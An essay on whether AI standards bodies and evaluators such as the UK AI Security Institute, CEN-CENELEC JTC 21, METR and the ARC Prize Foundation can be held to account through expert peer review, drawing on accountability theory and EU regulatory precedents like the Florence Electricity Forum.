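# Can expert peers hold AI standards bodies and evaluators to account?

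## Standards bodies and evaluators without legal powers, and what accountability means

AI standards bodies write technical rules for artificial intelligence, and AI evaluators test what AI models can do. Governments and companies rely on their work, yet most of these organisations cannot order anyone to do anything, and no legislature supervises them closely. They largely produce soft law, meaning standards, codes and guidance that influence conduct without being legally binding. It is therefore unclear whom they answer to. Voters are far removed from their work, and few could assess a test protocol. One proposal is to have other experts assess their work, through peer review, comparison of results and a duty to give reasons.

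### Four bodies and where their influence comes from

UK ministers set up the AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions. The Star, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), described four experts there trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. Developers share their models voluntarily, and the institute has no legal power to compel them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Delegation here means that ministers have given a task to a part of government and may change it or take it back. The US Commerce Department needed only an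 announcement to make such a change in June 2025, when it said it would remake the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Abdu and Jacobs discuss this change in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (2026).

A technical standards committee can gain influence when a law refers to its standards. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, drafts standards to support the EU's AI Act. The European Commission delegated this work through a written request adopted in May 2023, more than a year before the Act appeared in the Official Journal, and CEN and CENELEC accepted, according to a timeline from the Council of the European Union. Firms don't have to follow the finished standards, but the Commission reviews each one against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. The law then presumes that a firm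 following the standard complies with the matching provision. The Commission calls this "presumption of conformity" in its *General FAQ*. It announced the first such citation under the Act on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard, EN 18286:2026, covers the quality management systems that Article 17 requires from providers of high-risk AI systems, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

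Private evaluators such as METR, a Californian non-profit that tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks, get access to unreleased models through contracts or looser agreements with the developer. A House of Commons committee heard in 2026 that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access, and that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them (Society for Computers & Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). If an evaluator's work counts as delegated at all, the developer delegates it, so the company being tested is also the principal, the party that assigns the task.

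Nobody delegated any powers to the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that publishes reasoning benchmarks for AI models. Its influence rests on reputation, and its scores matter because researchers, companies and officials pay attention to them. The foundation openly seeks that attention. Abdu and Jacobs quote its statement that it regards benchmarks as "both technical tools and diplomatic levers".

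### Explanation, debate and consequences

*Understanding Accountability in Democratic Governance* (Papadopoulos, 2023) describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is the person, group or institution to which the actor must explain itself. It divides this relation into three steps. First, the actor explains and justifies its conduct, giving information about its procedures, performance or results. A debate may follow, in which the forum asks questions and passes judgement. The last step is a consequence, which can be a sanction, a reward, or a correction that the actor makes because the forum requires it or because the exchange has revealed the need.

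Each of these steps can happen without the next. A body may report fully and face no serious questions, or face hard questions and no consequences. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, put detailed questions to the European Commission about its review of AI standards and about how transparent and inclusive the drafting is. The Commission replied with an account of the process, and in November 2026 the Ombudsman asked it for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had explained itself and been questioned, but an ombudsman can only make recommendations. Her remit also covers only the EU institutions, so she can reach CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations, only through the Commission.

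Accountability is a restraint on power that operates after the fact. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, contrast it with checks and balances, which stop an action unless several parties agree to it. A presidential veto is a check, and impeachment is a form of accountability. By the same reasoning, a law that barred a developer from releasing a model until a testing institute approved it would be a check on the developer. Requiring the institute to defend its findings afterwards would hold it to account.

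Papadopoulos follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in distinguishing three purposes of accountability, which are democratic control of those who make rules, prevention of abuses of power, and learning. An arrangement may serve one purpose well and another badly. Learning is closest to what Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin call dynamic accountability, in which a body justifies its choices to informed peers while the rules are still being worked out. Papadopoulos leaves out experts who influence policy without a mandate to issue binding decisions, a group that includes most AI evaluators, on the ground that they are not politically accountable.

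### Who has the right to judge

A forum needs some ground for demanding answers, and in politics there are two main ones. The forum may have delegated the power in question, as voters do to representatives and ministers do to officials, or it may be affected by how others use that power. Papadopoulos warns against merging the two, since the people affected by a decision are often not the people who authorised it. For example, the Commission requested the AI Act standards. A job applicant whom a high-risk AI system rejects had no part in that request, but has an obvious interest in how well the standards work.

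Grant and Keohane find the same split behind many disputes over international bodies. Officials of the World Bank can show that they answer to their superiors and to the states that fund the Bank. Campaigners reply that it does not answer to the poor people whose lives its policies change. Both descriptions are accurate, and calling for "more accountability" does not settle which group the Bank should answer to. Grant and Keohane add that anyone who looks only at delegated power will miss organisations that gained power without delegation, such as firms and campaign groups. A benchmark provider also gains its power this way.

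It is hard to limit who counts as affected by a decision. Grant and Keohane observe that if being affected were enough for a say, everyone who buys petrol could take part in the deliberations of OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters. A test of a widely used AI model might affect most people online. Those who claim to be affected must also show that the decision caused their trouble, and Papadopoulos notes that such claims compete and provoke dispute.

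Delegation also has two versions, principal–agent and trustee. In the first, the agent should do what the principal wants, and any departure is a failure. In the second, the trustee has discretion and answers for using it in line with the duties of the office. Judges are the standard example, since their duties include refusing to bend the law for those who appointed them. An evaluator who reported only what a minister or a paying developer hoped to hear would be an obedient agent but a poor trustee. The trustee version suits expert bodies better, but it makes them harder to judge, because whoever judges them must be able to tell sound technical discretion from carelessness or bias. Peer judgement is appealing largely because expert peers may have that ability.

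### Seven ways of holding power to account

Grant and Keohane identified seven accountability mechanisms that operate in world politics, even though it has no electorate to vote anyone out.

| Mechanism | Who judges | Who answers | What the judged party may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation | A subordinate official | Career opportunities |
| Supervisory | States | A multilateral organisation and its head | Freedom to act, or office |
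| Fiscal | Funders | The agency they fund | Part of its budget |
| Legal | Courts | An official or agency | Authority; in serious cases, liberty |
| Market | Investors and consumers | A firm or government | Capital, or capital at a good price |
| Peer | Similar organisations | An organisation and its leaders | Network ties, and with them others' support |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | An individual or agency | Reputation, prestige, self-esteem |

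Hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability rely heavily on delegation. Market, peer and reputational accountability involve forms of participation, though the participants are investors and customers in the market kind and rival organisations in the peer kind. Most bodies face several kinds at once. The UK institute answers to ministers and depends on public money, while JTC 21 works under something close to supervision by the Commission. Private evaluators depend on funders or clients. A benchmark provider depends mainly on its reputation, though it also needs funding.

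In the peer mechanism, organisations rate one another's work, and one with a poor rating struggles to win the cooperation it needs. Campaign groups, for instance, assess the quality of the information they get from other groups. Grant and Keohane give the example of Greenpeace's 1995 campaign against Shell's plan to dispose of the Brent Spar, an oil installation in the North Sea. Greenpeace alleged that the installation held 5,000 tons of oil, but later admitted that this was a large overestimate, and an independent marine certification body broadly confirmed Shell's figures. Grant and Keohane argue that if a group raises too many false alarms, other groups, the press and donors stop listening to it. The peer and reputational mechanisms overlap in practice, as they do in this example, where the certifier was hardly a peer of Greenpeace and part of the damage came through public opinion.

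Grant and Keohane are sceptical of peer accountability among governments. Securities regulators, central bankers and other specialist officials work together in informal networks, where they can demand information from one another and punish misbehaviour. But these networks are seldom transparent, the public has no part in them, and there is no public standard for judging their members. Cooperation can become collusion against outsiders, and the main protection against that is the members' differing interests. Grant and Keohane rate the constraint on such networks as "quite weak". The threat of losing network ties also works only on a body that needs them. An evaluator with its own money and its own access to the models could ignore much of its peers' disapproval.

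### Whether peer pressure is accountability at all

The legal scholar Richard Stewart has argued for a much narrower definition, which Keohane (2006) describes and replies to in *Memo for the November 17 Accountability Workshop*. Stewart limits accountability to cases with specific entitlements: one identified party must account to another, under definite requirements, and there must be a right to evaluate and impose sanctions. This includes electoral, hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal arrangements but excludes market, peer and reputational pressure, which Stewart calls "other responsiveness-promoting measures".

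Keohane accepts the distinction but rejects the label, preferring to call the two groups "specific" and "diffuse" accountability. He says a definition can be more or less useful but cannot be correct. He also objects to a sharp line between the groups, because they vary in power, meaning how far those judging can help or hamper those being judged by granting or withholding resources. Supervisors and courts usually have more of this power than peers, but in a given case peers can have more. He points out that tenured academics answer more effectively to peer review and reputation than to their supervisors or funders.

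Keohane's use of "accountability" is better than Stewart's, because a scale leaves room for strong peer arrangements that Stewart's line would hide. Keohane's academic example is less reassuring, though. Peer review influences academics largely because it decides what journals publish and which projects get grants, and an AI evaluator's peers might control nothing comparable. Stewart's entitlements also remain a good test of whether an arrangement would survive a serious disagreement, since a body that explains itself only out of courtesy can stop when one arises.

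Stewart had noted that the European Commission's proposals nearly always pass without change. Keohane replied in the memo that we can't infer anything from this about the effect of deliberation, because the Commission would canvass opinion first and propose what could pass. Similarly, a review that never ends in a sanction may be ineffective, or those under review may have changed their behavior in anticipation of it.

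### Legitimacy, and two meanings of "benchmark"

Legitimacy differs from accountability. A body is legitimate when people accept, or ought to accept, its authority as rightful, and it is accountable when it answers to others for what it does. The two depend on each other, because judging a body requires some agreement on which standards to apply and who may apply them.

Legitimacy can come from the participation of those concerned. It can also come from fair procedure, as when a body follows its charter and voting rules; Grant and Keohane call this "input" or "process" legitimacy. A third source is good results. Abdu and Jacobs describe how traditional standard-setting draws on all three. Standards are presented as the best way of doing something, and they emerge from procedures meant to produce consensus. The International Organization for Standardization has strict voting procedures and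 rules for balanced representation, while the Internet Engineering Task Force requires only "rough consensus". Around the 1980s, small consortia of firms began to write standards faster by giving up wider participation and deliberation.

Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI evaluations are given the authority of standards without the procedures that earned standards that authority. In other technical fields, people agree on a standard before testing against it, but in AI the tests come first and take the standard's place. These tests often come from developers with products to sell. Good results can't make up for the missing procedures, because a test may measure the wrong thing. GPT-4 passed the bar exam, for example, but practising law is a different activity. Abdu and Jacobs also point out that industry has a history of dominating standard-setting, and they doubt that turning evaluations into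 standards would resolve the political disputes.

Technical skill also gives an evaluator authority over only some questions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised "publicly accountable evaluations" when it founded the UK institute. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praised the institute's expertise but concluded that decisions about which risks society should accept belong to a government accountable to Parliament. A panel of other testers can check whether a test of a model's hacking ability was sound, but it has no better claim than the institute to decide how much hacking ability is tolerable, because that is a political question.

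"Benchmark" has two meanings here. An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI models, often with a ranked leaderboard. Benchmarking, in the study of organisations, means comparing the performance of several bodies to judge or improve them. Grant and Keohane cite a 2003 example of the second kind, in which the One World Trust, a research group, rated seven campaign groups, six firms and five multilateral organisations on matters such as complaint procedures and access to information. The trust found no significant difference between the three types. A benchmark provider could itself be compared with other organisations in this way, but the comparison would not examine its test scores.

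### Five questions for any such body

Papadopoulos's three steps and the two grounds for judging lead to five questions that apply to a ministry's testing unit as well as to a private laboratory:

1. Who may demand an explanation? The answer may be a party with a right to one, or a peer who can only ask.
2. What does that party get to see? A published summary supports much less scrutiny than raw results or access to the model.
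3. Can it question the body, and press further when the answer is poor?
4. What follows from a bad verdict? Possibilities run from lost funding or lost cooperation to mere embarrassment, and include changes that the body makes beforehand to avoid one.
5. Can the public find out and act? People who delegated nothing may still bear the consequences, and experts who answer only to one another can leave them outside.

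## The argument for answering to expert peers, and the democratic objection

The idea of dynamic accountability comes from research on how the European Union makes rules. Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, describe a cycle called experimentalist governance. Member states and EU institutions agree on a broad goal, such as "good water status", and on ways to measure progress towards it. National ministries and regulators then pursue the goal as they see fit. In exchange, they report their results and take part in a peer review that compares them with others who tried something different. The participants periodically revise the goal, the measures and the procedures, and may bring in newcomers whose views have come to seem indispensable.

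A fixed rule can't serve as the test of anyone's conduct in this cycle, because the rule may change as people learn from applying it. Sabel and Zeitlin argue that the participants can be accountable all the same. Their argument has four steps:

1. To control an agent, a principal must know the goal well enough to give instructions and to recognise success.
2. In some kinds of work people discover the goal only as they go along, so nobody can play the principal's part.
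3. Only people with similar knowledge can then judge whether someone had good reasons for a choice.
4. Accountability in such work therefore means justifying one's choices to peers.

### When nobody can give precise instructions

Representative democracy normally relies on a chain of delegation from voters through the legislature to the administration. Control through this chain works well when success is easy to recognise. For example, a ministry that orders a bridge able to carry 40-tonne lorries can check whether the finished bridge can carry them.

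Legislators and officials very often lack a clear idea of what they want. Sabel and Zeitlin call this the "open secret" of administrative law. They say ordinary delegation can work despite some ignorance, as long as at least one participant can survey the possible solutions, but it fails when people have to learn what problem they are solving by trying to solve it. The supposed agents are then also deciding the goal, and it is no longer clear who is instructing whom.

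For the rest of the argument, they draw on 2003 work by Nicolaides and co-authors on how national authorities carry out EU policy. That work starts with a conventional model in which the EU is the principal and the national authorities are its agents. Each authority interprets EU directives in its own interest, and the EU tries to limit this drift. Nicolaides and co-authors then suppose that the EU has only a rough idea of its own goals. In that case, an authority that drifts may stumble on a solution that the EU had overlooked and prefers to anything it had considered. If the EU punished every departure from its instructions, it would lose this way of learning.

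Their answer was to give agents discretion but make them defend how they use it, before people who know enough to evaluate the defence. They set three requirements. The agent must:

- show how it took account of the effects of its decisions on others;
- explain its decisions sufficiently;
- be liable to challenge in court and, preferably, to some kind of periodic peer review.

They wanted peer review because "only peers have the same knowledge to evaluate the agent's explanations".

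In this scheme, Nicolaides and co-authors require legal challenge and would prefer to add peer review. A judge may know little about water chemistry but can still ask whether a regulator gave reasons, considered the people affected and stayed within the law. Many AI evaluators would fall outside this requirement because courts ordinarily review the decisions of public authorities. A private evaluator such as METR, or a benchmark provider such as the ARC Prize Foundation, may face no comparable challenge to its findings. Peer review would then have to substitute for legal challenge, although Nicolaides and co-authors proposed it only as an addition.

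The principal also keeps an important role in the 2003 model, because the EU can recognise a better solution when a national authority produces one, even though it cannot describe the best one in advance. Sabel and Zeitlin go further and argue that, in the extreme case, peer review replaces control by a principal, and accountability then does not depend on a central authority delegating tasks. That conclusion holds only where nobody outside the work can recognise success even afterwards. Where a minister or a parliament can, the argument supports the weaker conclusion that principals should give loose instructions and take expert advice before they judge the results.

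*Democratic Experimentalism or Capitalist Synchronization?* raises the worry that related proposals by Joshua Cohen, Michael Dorf, Archon Fung and Sabel neglect the traditional virtues of the rule of law. One such virtue is that people can find out in advance what the law requires of them, which is harder when rules change as they are applied. The right to go to court is only a partial remedy, since a judge with no settled rule to apply can check little more than procedure and reasons.

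Sabel and Zeitlin acknowledge that peer review on its own can be ineffective, because those under review may ignore recommendations that carry no penalty. It can even be unworkable, because participants who face no sanction may take part only for show or doctor their information to look good. Their remedy is outside pressure, above all a penalty default, which is an outcome everyone dislikes that an authority will impose if the parties fail to cooperate. Peer review of AI evaluators would likewise need outside pressure, such as a government ready to regulate testing or clients ready to leave.

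### More accountability, less democracy

Even if peer review works well and every evaluator gives its peers honest, detailed answers, citizens may be unable to find out what these experts decided or to remove anyone responsible. *Problems of democratic accountability in network and multi level-governance* (Papadopoulos, 2007) raises this kind of objection to policy networks, in which officials, experts, firms and campaign groups make or carry out policy together. *Accountability and Multi-level Governance* (Papadopoulos, 2010) traces the democratic deficit to four features of such networks: their low visibility, their separation from elected institutions, their composition, and the spread of decisions across many levels.

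Few citizens know that these networks exist, and journalists rarely have the interest or expertise to cover the networks' routine work. Members often keep discussions informal and private to make compromise easier. Since many people contribute to a decision, each can blame the others when it turns out badly. Publishing more documents helps, but Papadopoulos points out that publication alone imposes no sanction.

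Parliaments can in principle overrule a network or supervise it, but their members lack the time and expertise. Civil servants usually decide who joins a network and what it discusses. They answer to ministers, who face voters. Papadopoulos considers the officials' accountability to voters fictitious because this chain is so long and their discretion so wide. Voters then punish ministers for choices that other people made. Parliaments that try to regain control may have to become secretive. Papadopoulos cites research by Auel, who found that national parliaments were better informed about their governments' European negotiations when they took part in informal talks out of public view.

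Elected politicians seldom sit at the centre of a network. Most members are officials, experts, interest groups or firms, and none of them answers directly to the public as a whole. Firms answer to shareholders, for example, and campaign groups answer to donors and sometimes to members. Experts are an odd case because their credibility depends on being independent. That independence makes their judgement useful but also puts it beyond direct democratic control.

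Policy may also pass through local, national, European and international bodies, which makes it harder still to say who decided what. People who take part at several levels must satisfy their negotiating partners as well as those who sent them. Papadopoulos expects the partners to prevail, because they are close at hand and know what happened. A national expert on a European standards committee might tell colleagues at home that the other delegations insisted on a concession, and the colleagues could hardly check.

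The 2007 list was slightly different. According to *Accountability in transgovernmental networks* (Van Osch, 2022), its four items were weak representation of citizens, lack of visibility, the importance of peer accountability, and the multi-level aspect. By 2010 peer accountability was described as partly a result of the other features. Network members drift towards answering to one another because they are close to their peers and far from the public.

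Networks may still answer to courts, ombudsmen, expert reviewers and user councils. There may even be too many of these overseers, since people under constant scrutiny can become defensive and avoid risks. But the overseers often did not give the networks their power and may have aims of their own, so Papadopoulos thinks they cannot replace voters. He concludes that such arrangements can increase accountability while reducing democracy.

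The democratic objection applies more strongly to JTC 21 than to most AI evaluators. Papadopoulos regards missing authorisation as more troubling when a network issues binding decisions than when it only gives advice. Most AI evaluators only give advice, while JTC 21's standards can carry legal weight under the AI Act. Van Osch points out that scholars have often asserted an accountability deficit in networks of government officials without the empirical studies to show whether one exists. She expects the kind of accountability to vary with how formal a network is and what it does.

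### Peers who think alike

Papadopoulos (2021), in *Political accountability in EU multi-level governance*, accepts that the fear of losing partners' trust can improve conduct, as the political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued about agencies in international networks. But he says this pressure serves the common good only if the network is sufficiently representative or its members share strong public-minded values. To be representative, the network must not shut out weaker interests or people who reject its prevailing outlook. He calls these conditions quite demanding.

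Self-interest is one obstacle. Members of a network can gain benefits such as influence or early information, and they have reason to keep these within a small circle and let outsiders bear the burdens. Another obstacle is group-think. People who start with similar opinions tend to reinforce one another's views when they deliberate, and the trust that makes them willing to share information can also stop them from criticising each other.

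AI evaluation is vulnerable on both counts. Few people are competent to review a test of an advanced model. Many of them have similar training, and some have worked for the companies whose models they test or may want to later. Evaluators who depend on developers for access to unreleased models also share an interest in staying on good terms with those developers. A panel of such people might well find a statistical mistake in a report but overlook an assumption they all share.

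Bringing in reviewers from other fields, such as epidemiology or aviation safety, would reduce this danger. But these reviewers would know less about the models, which would weaken the case for peer review, since similar knowledge was the reason for turning to peers. A mixed panel seems the best compromise, but it would need enough outsiders to resist the insiders on points where the insiders know more.

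### The defence of government networks

Scholars of international law had a similar argument about networks of government officials. Slaughter (2004), in *Disaggregated Sovereignty*, describes police investigators, financial regulators, judges and legislators who work directly with their counterparts abroad. She argues that governments need such networks to keep up with companies and criminals that operate across borders. The networks also spread good practice and give members a reason to protect their reputations with one another.

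Her democratic argument is that voters elected some of the members, and elected politicians appointed the others. In looser networks of firms, campaigners and officials, by contrast, it is never clear who is exercising power on behalf of whom. The critics Slaughter reviews still fear that central bankers or environmental regulators who meet regularly will come to see deeply political trade-offs as neutral technical questions, and that meeting abroad lets them escape the pressures they would face at home. One critic, Antonio Perez, accused such networks of adopting "Platonic Guardianship", after the philosopher-rulers in Plato's *Republic*.

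Slaughter (2004), in *Accountability in Global Governance Through Transnational Networks*, responds to the charge that transnational networks are unaccountable by asking to whom they should be accountable, a question Grant and Keohane raised about the World Bank. She argues that each official in these networks answers to a national constituency, but together they form a system of global governance that must somehow also answer to the global community. In *Disaggregated Sovereignty*, she wants officials to be as accountable at home for their work abroad as for their domestic work. She also suggests making the networks easier to see and approach, and building more networks of legislators.

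Slaughter acknowledges that greater openness can give organised pressure groups easier access. Shapiro (2001), in *Administrative Law Unbounded*, described this problem in the expert committees that fill in the details of EU legislation. Virtually every interest group had found a place on them, but most citizens did not know the committees existed, so in practice the process was open only to those who already took an interest.

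Shapiro compared this with a parliamentary system of two disciplined parties, where voters know whom to blame. He did not idealise that system, in which a cabinet can ignore minorities as long as it keeps its majority. Networks let more groups take part, but voters can no longer tell whom to reward or punish. A reform that widens participation may therefore make responsibility less clear, and vice versa.

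The defence works best for the government testing institutes. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute answer to ministers, who answer to Parliament, although this is the kind of long chain that Papadopoulos distrusts. The defence doesn't apply to METR or the ARC Prize Foundation, because no elected politician appointed their staff. Private evaluators need another basis for their authority, such as the quality of their work or the consent of those who rely on it.

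### Who represents the public

Fossum (2012), in *Reflections on experimentalist governance*, found Sabel and Zeitlin's idea useful for understanding policymaking in large and diverse political systems. He doubted that anyone could assess its contribution to democracy without attending more systematically to representation. Peer review lacks the equality of an election, in which each citizen has one vote, because it gives a place to people with relevant knowledge and perhaps to others with a recognised stake. Papadopoulos adds that the officials who must explain themselves often decide whose stake is strong enough to count.

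Sabel and Zeitlin had conceded part of this in 2007. They wrote that rules made in this way are not democratic merely because their makers are accountable, since in a democracy citizens must also make the law jointly and as equals. They made the more limited claim that peer review forces experts and officials to disclose their evidence and compare their methods with rival ones. This, they argued, unsettles entrenched authority, including that of the experts, and gives citizens material they can use to contest official proposals. They thought it may in time clear the way for a reconstruction of democracy, but left a full democratic justification to another project.

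That position answers the fear of a closed elite better than it answers Fossum. It explains how people outside a network might learn enough to object, but not who would speak for those with no organisation or expertise, or why officials would have to listen. It also depends on publicity. Sabel and Zeitlin call transparency the precondition for everything else, citing the European Food Safety Authority, which published the minutes of its board meetings and opened some of the meetings to the public. Papadopoulos objects that peer accountability within networks is itself opaque. There can be good reasons for secrecy in AI, because a full report on whether a model can help build a weapon might help someone build one. A confidential review could improve the test behind such a report without giving citizens anything to act on.

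### What experts can and cannot settle about AI

Much of AI regulation does seem to involve goals that people must work out as they go. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that AI presents regulators with fundamental uncertainty, whereas earlier digital laws dealt with more familiar concerns such as privacy and defamation. His main question is whether the EU's AI Act will become the model for the rest of the world. He thinks it will more likely be one approach among several, with regulators in different countries learning from one another. He sees this as a case of experimentalist governance.

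The contents of the Act are part of his evidence. EU legislators left open exactly which risks providers and regulators should monitor and which tests are appropriate. They also adopted two strategies for supervision. National authorities do most of the supervision of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and border control, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. For those models, companies, academics, public agencies and civil society groups help draw up codes of practice. Crum suggests that one strategy may eventually dominate the other. Developers keep considerable freedom as long as they document and justify their choices, a requirement that resembles the duty to explain that Nicolaides and co-authors proposed.

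Open rules are only part of the experimentalist cycle. Sabel and Zeitlin also require participants to compare their results regularly and use them to revise the rules. Crum shows that the Act allows this, but he wrote too early to show that it happens. Providers of high-risk systems essentially certify their own risk management, so a provider could justify its choices at length in documents that no peer ever compares with another provider's.

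The uncertainty is easiest to see when evaluators measure dangerous capabilities. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot would help an amateur make a biological weapon. It can't run the real experiment, so it has to choose stand-in tasks, find volunteers who resemble likely attackers, and decide how hard to try to get round the model's refusals. A low score may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the testers failed to draw it out. A high score on written questions may not carry over to laboratory work. No minister could settle these matters by instruction, and experts disagree about them too. Peers are well placed to help, because another team can repeat the test with a better method and show what the first team missed.

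Some questions about an evaluation are much easier to answer, such as whether the testers followed their own protocol or disclosed who paid them. A minister or a client can demand both in advance, and anyone with access to the records, including an ordinary auditor, can check. Where the standard is this clear, the usual principal-agent relation works, and there is no need to leave judgement to peers.

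The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee assigned decisions about acceptable risk to an accountable government, and a simple calculation shows why technical knowledge cannot settle them. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing it if it is, and *C* the cost of holding it back if it is not. Someone who wants to keep the expected loss as low as possible will hold the model back when

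*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If *H* is 99 times as large as *C*, the model should stay off the market whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 per cent. If *H* is only nine times as large, the threshold is 10 per cent. Two panels that agree about the test and put the probability at 5 per cent would therefore give opposite advice if one used the first ratio and the other used the second. Experts can help to estimate parts of *H* and *C*, such as the number of people at risk, but they have no special standing to say how much delay to a useful product is justified to save one life, or who should bear the danger.

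Technical standards can hide value choices of this sort. Shapiro gives the example of a government engineer working on a new bridge, who must refuse any design below the profession's minimum standard, whatever the other considerations. But that minimum comes from stress tables and similar tools, which already contain a chosen level of acceptable risk and a balance between extra cost and extra safety. The profession has therefore made a public decision, even if everyone involved thinks of it as engineering. A pass mark in an AI safety test could work in the same way. Reviewers might check carefully that the test measured what it was meant to measure without asking who chose the mark.

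The argument for peer accountability fails for choices like these. A legislature may well not know how much AI risk it is willing to accept, and its members may change their minds as evidence arrives. But testers don't know how much risk the public would accept either, so the legislature's uncertainty is no reason to let testers decide. Evaluators can't avoid every value choice, since even deciding which dangers to test for first means setting priorities, but they can state these choices openly so that ministers or legislators can change them.

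EU legislators made some of the choices themselves by banning certain uses of AI outright and listing the areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement, in which AI systems may count as high-risk. Crum notes that the list serves as a proxy for risk, instead of defining risk by particular harms. Legislators left much of the detail to technical standards, and a committee that writes them may still have to make value choices, such as how often a recruitment system can wrongly reject a qualified applicant.

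## Peer review among European regulators

Peer review should look strongest among the European regulators that inspired the theory of dynamic accountability. Sabel and Zeitlin found versions of the experimentalist cycle in fields including electricity, medicines, pensions and maritime safety. They mostly described how these regulators were meant to work, because the evidence available in 2007 did not allow a full assessment of results. Later research and a financial crisis have tested some of the designs.

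### How the cycle runs

EU water policy is a convenient example. The Water Framework Directive of 2000 replaced seven more detailed laws, and its application follows the experimentalist cycle closely:

1. **A shared goal.** The EU institutions and member states agreed that Europe's waters should reach "good" status by 2015. They deliberately left open much of what "good" meant, including how to measure it.
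2. **Local discretion.** National authorities draw up their own plans for managing water.
3. **Regular reporting.** Governments send the European Commission these plans and their programmes for monitoring water quality.
4. **Comparison.** The Commission publishes progress reports with scoreboards. The benchmarks behind them come from a forum that national water officials set up in 2001, although the directive had not mentioned one.
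5. **Revision.** Working groups in the forum update their technical guidance as experience accumulates.

A country that makes poor progress is expected to produce a credible improvement plan that draws on what its peers have done. *EU Regulation Between Uniformity, Differentiation, and Experimentalism* (Zeitlin and Rangoni, 2022) lists four conditions under which the cycle suits a policy. The first three are that goals are uncertain, no single participant can impose a solution, and local circumstances differ a good deal. The fourth is that countries depend on one another enough to want joint solutions, but not so much that local experiments become too dangerous. This last condition is hard to meet in electricity and banking, because a failure in one country can quickly spread to others.

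### The Florence Electricity Forum

National or regional monopolies long supplied most of Europe's electricity. A 1996 EU directive began to open the market, but it gave governments wide discretion and contained no concrete rules for cross-border trade. The Commission lacked the expertise and the political support to write such rules itself. In 1998 it set up the Florence Forum, which brought together national regulators, ministries, grid operators, power companies, traders and consumer groups twice a year.

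Eberlein writes in *The Making of the European Energy Market* that at a typical meeting the regulators put forward a proposal and the grid operators had to respond. Everyone else could then join the debate. Participants could therefore press one another for reasons, but the forum's conclusions had no legal force.

The forum mainly had to decide how much operators should charge for electricity that crossed a border, and how to share out the limited capacity of the lines between countries. Hardly anyone had experience of either problem, so the forum began by consulting experts from Norway, New Zealand and the United States. The grid operators at first wanted to price each transaction separately, but the forum settled on a flat fee that gave access to the whole European grid.

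Participants compared the methods that different countries already used to share out capacity. In the late 1990s, capacity at most borders was allocated "first come, first served" or divided proportionally among applicants. The forum concluded that the auctions pioneered on the Spanish–French border worked better. Over the next decade, it followed trials of a new type of auction in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, and preferred this design to a rival arrangement that had given disappointing results between Germany and Denmark. Zeitlin and Rangoni stress that the participants agreed on these reforms before EU law required them. The cycle worked here as the theory predicts, since all the other groups could use one group's local experiment as evidence.

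Agreement was much harder when it would cost somebody money. Germany lies at the centre of the European grid and could expect to carry a lot of other countries' electricity. Countries in that position worried about recovering their costs and about cheap imports undercutting their own power stations. Countries that mainly bought or sold electricity abroad wanted cross-border charges to be as low as possible. Talks on these charges stalled for a long time, and the Commission turned to threats.

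One threat was legislation. At the height of the impasse the Commission proposed a regulation on cross-border trade, and at the next meeting it urged participants to disprove the accusation that the forum was "just a talking shop". The Commission cannot pass laws by itself, but this proposal had a fair chance because governments that had opened their markets resented the French monopoly EDF, which was buying companies abroad while its home market remained protected. The forum agreed on a provisional scheme and later, at its tenth meeting, agreed to abolish import and export charges. By then the Commission had secured approval for its regulation, which largely wrote the forum's solution into law.

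The other threat was competition law. Officials from the Commission's competition department attended the forum and reminded companies that obstruction could lead to a case that would leave them worse off than a compromise. When the German energy companies VEBA and VIAG wanted to merge to form E.ON, one of their concessions was to accept the forum's agreement on cross-border charges, which turned a recommendation into a commitment for one of the industry's leading firms.

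Eberlein doubts that such cases frightened the rest of the industry very much. Companies settled most of them out of court, without creating precedents, and the European Court of Justice had already rebuked the Commission for trying to force liberalisation through litigation. He also judges the forum by whether it produced rules and got them adopted, not by how the market performed. The market performed poorly. Reviews continued to find that new companies struggled to get access to the grid, and mergers had made the industry more concentrated.

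### Two kinds of threat

Sabel and Zeitlin see the Commission's threats in Florence as an example of a penalty default. The term comes from a 1989 analysis of contract law by Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner. If the law makes a seller who breaks a contract pay only for losses the seller could have foreseen, a buyer who faces an unusual risk has a reason to mention it before signing. The rule is useful because it brings out information, even if most buyers and sellers would have chosen a different one. Sabel and Zeitlin likewise expect the parties in regulation to share what they know to avoid the outcome they all fear.

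The shadow of hierarchy is an older idea that began as an explanation of bargaining between the state, unions and employers. The state could settle the matter tolerably well by itself, but it expects a better result from the unions and employers, who know more about it. They negotiate because they can estimate what the state would otherwise impose. EU employers' associations and unions, for example, may negotiate agreements that then become binding directives. According to Sabel and Zeitlin, this happens only when the EU is ready to legislate anyway and both sides think they can do better. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 introduced the procedure, and by 2007 this had happened six times.

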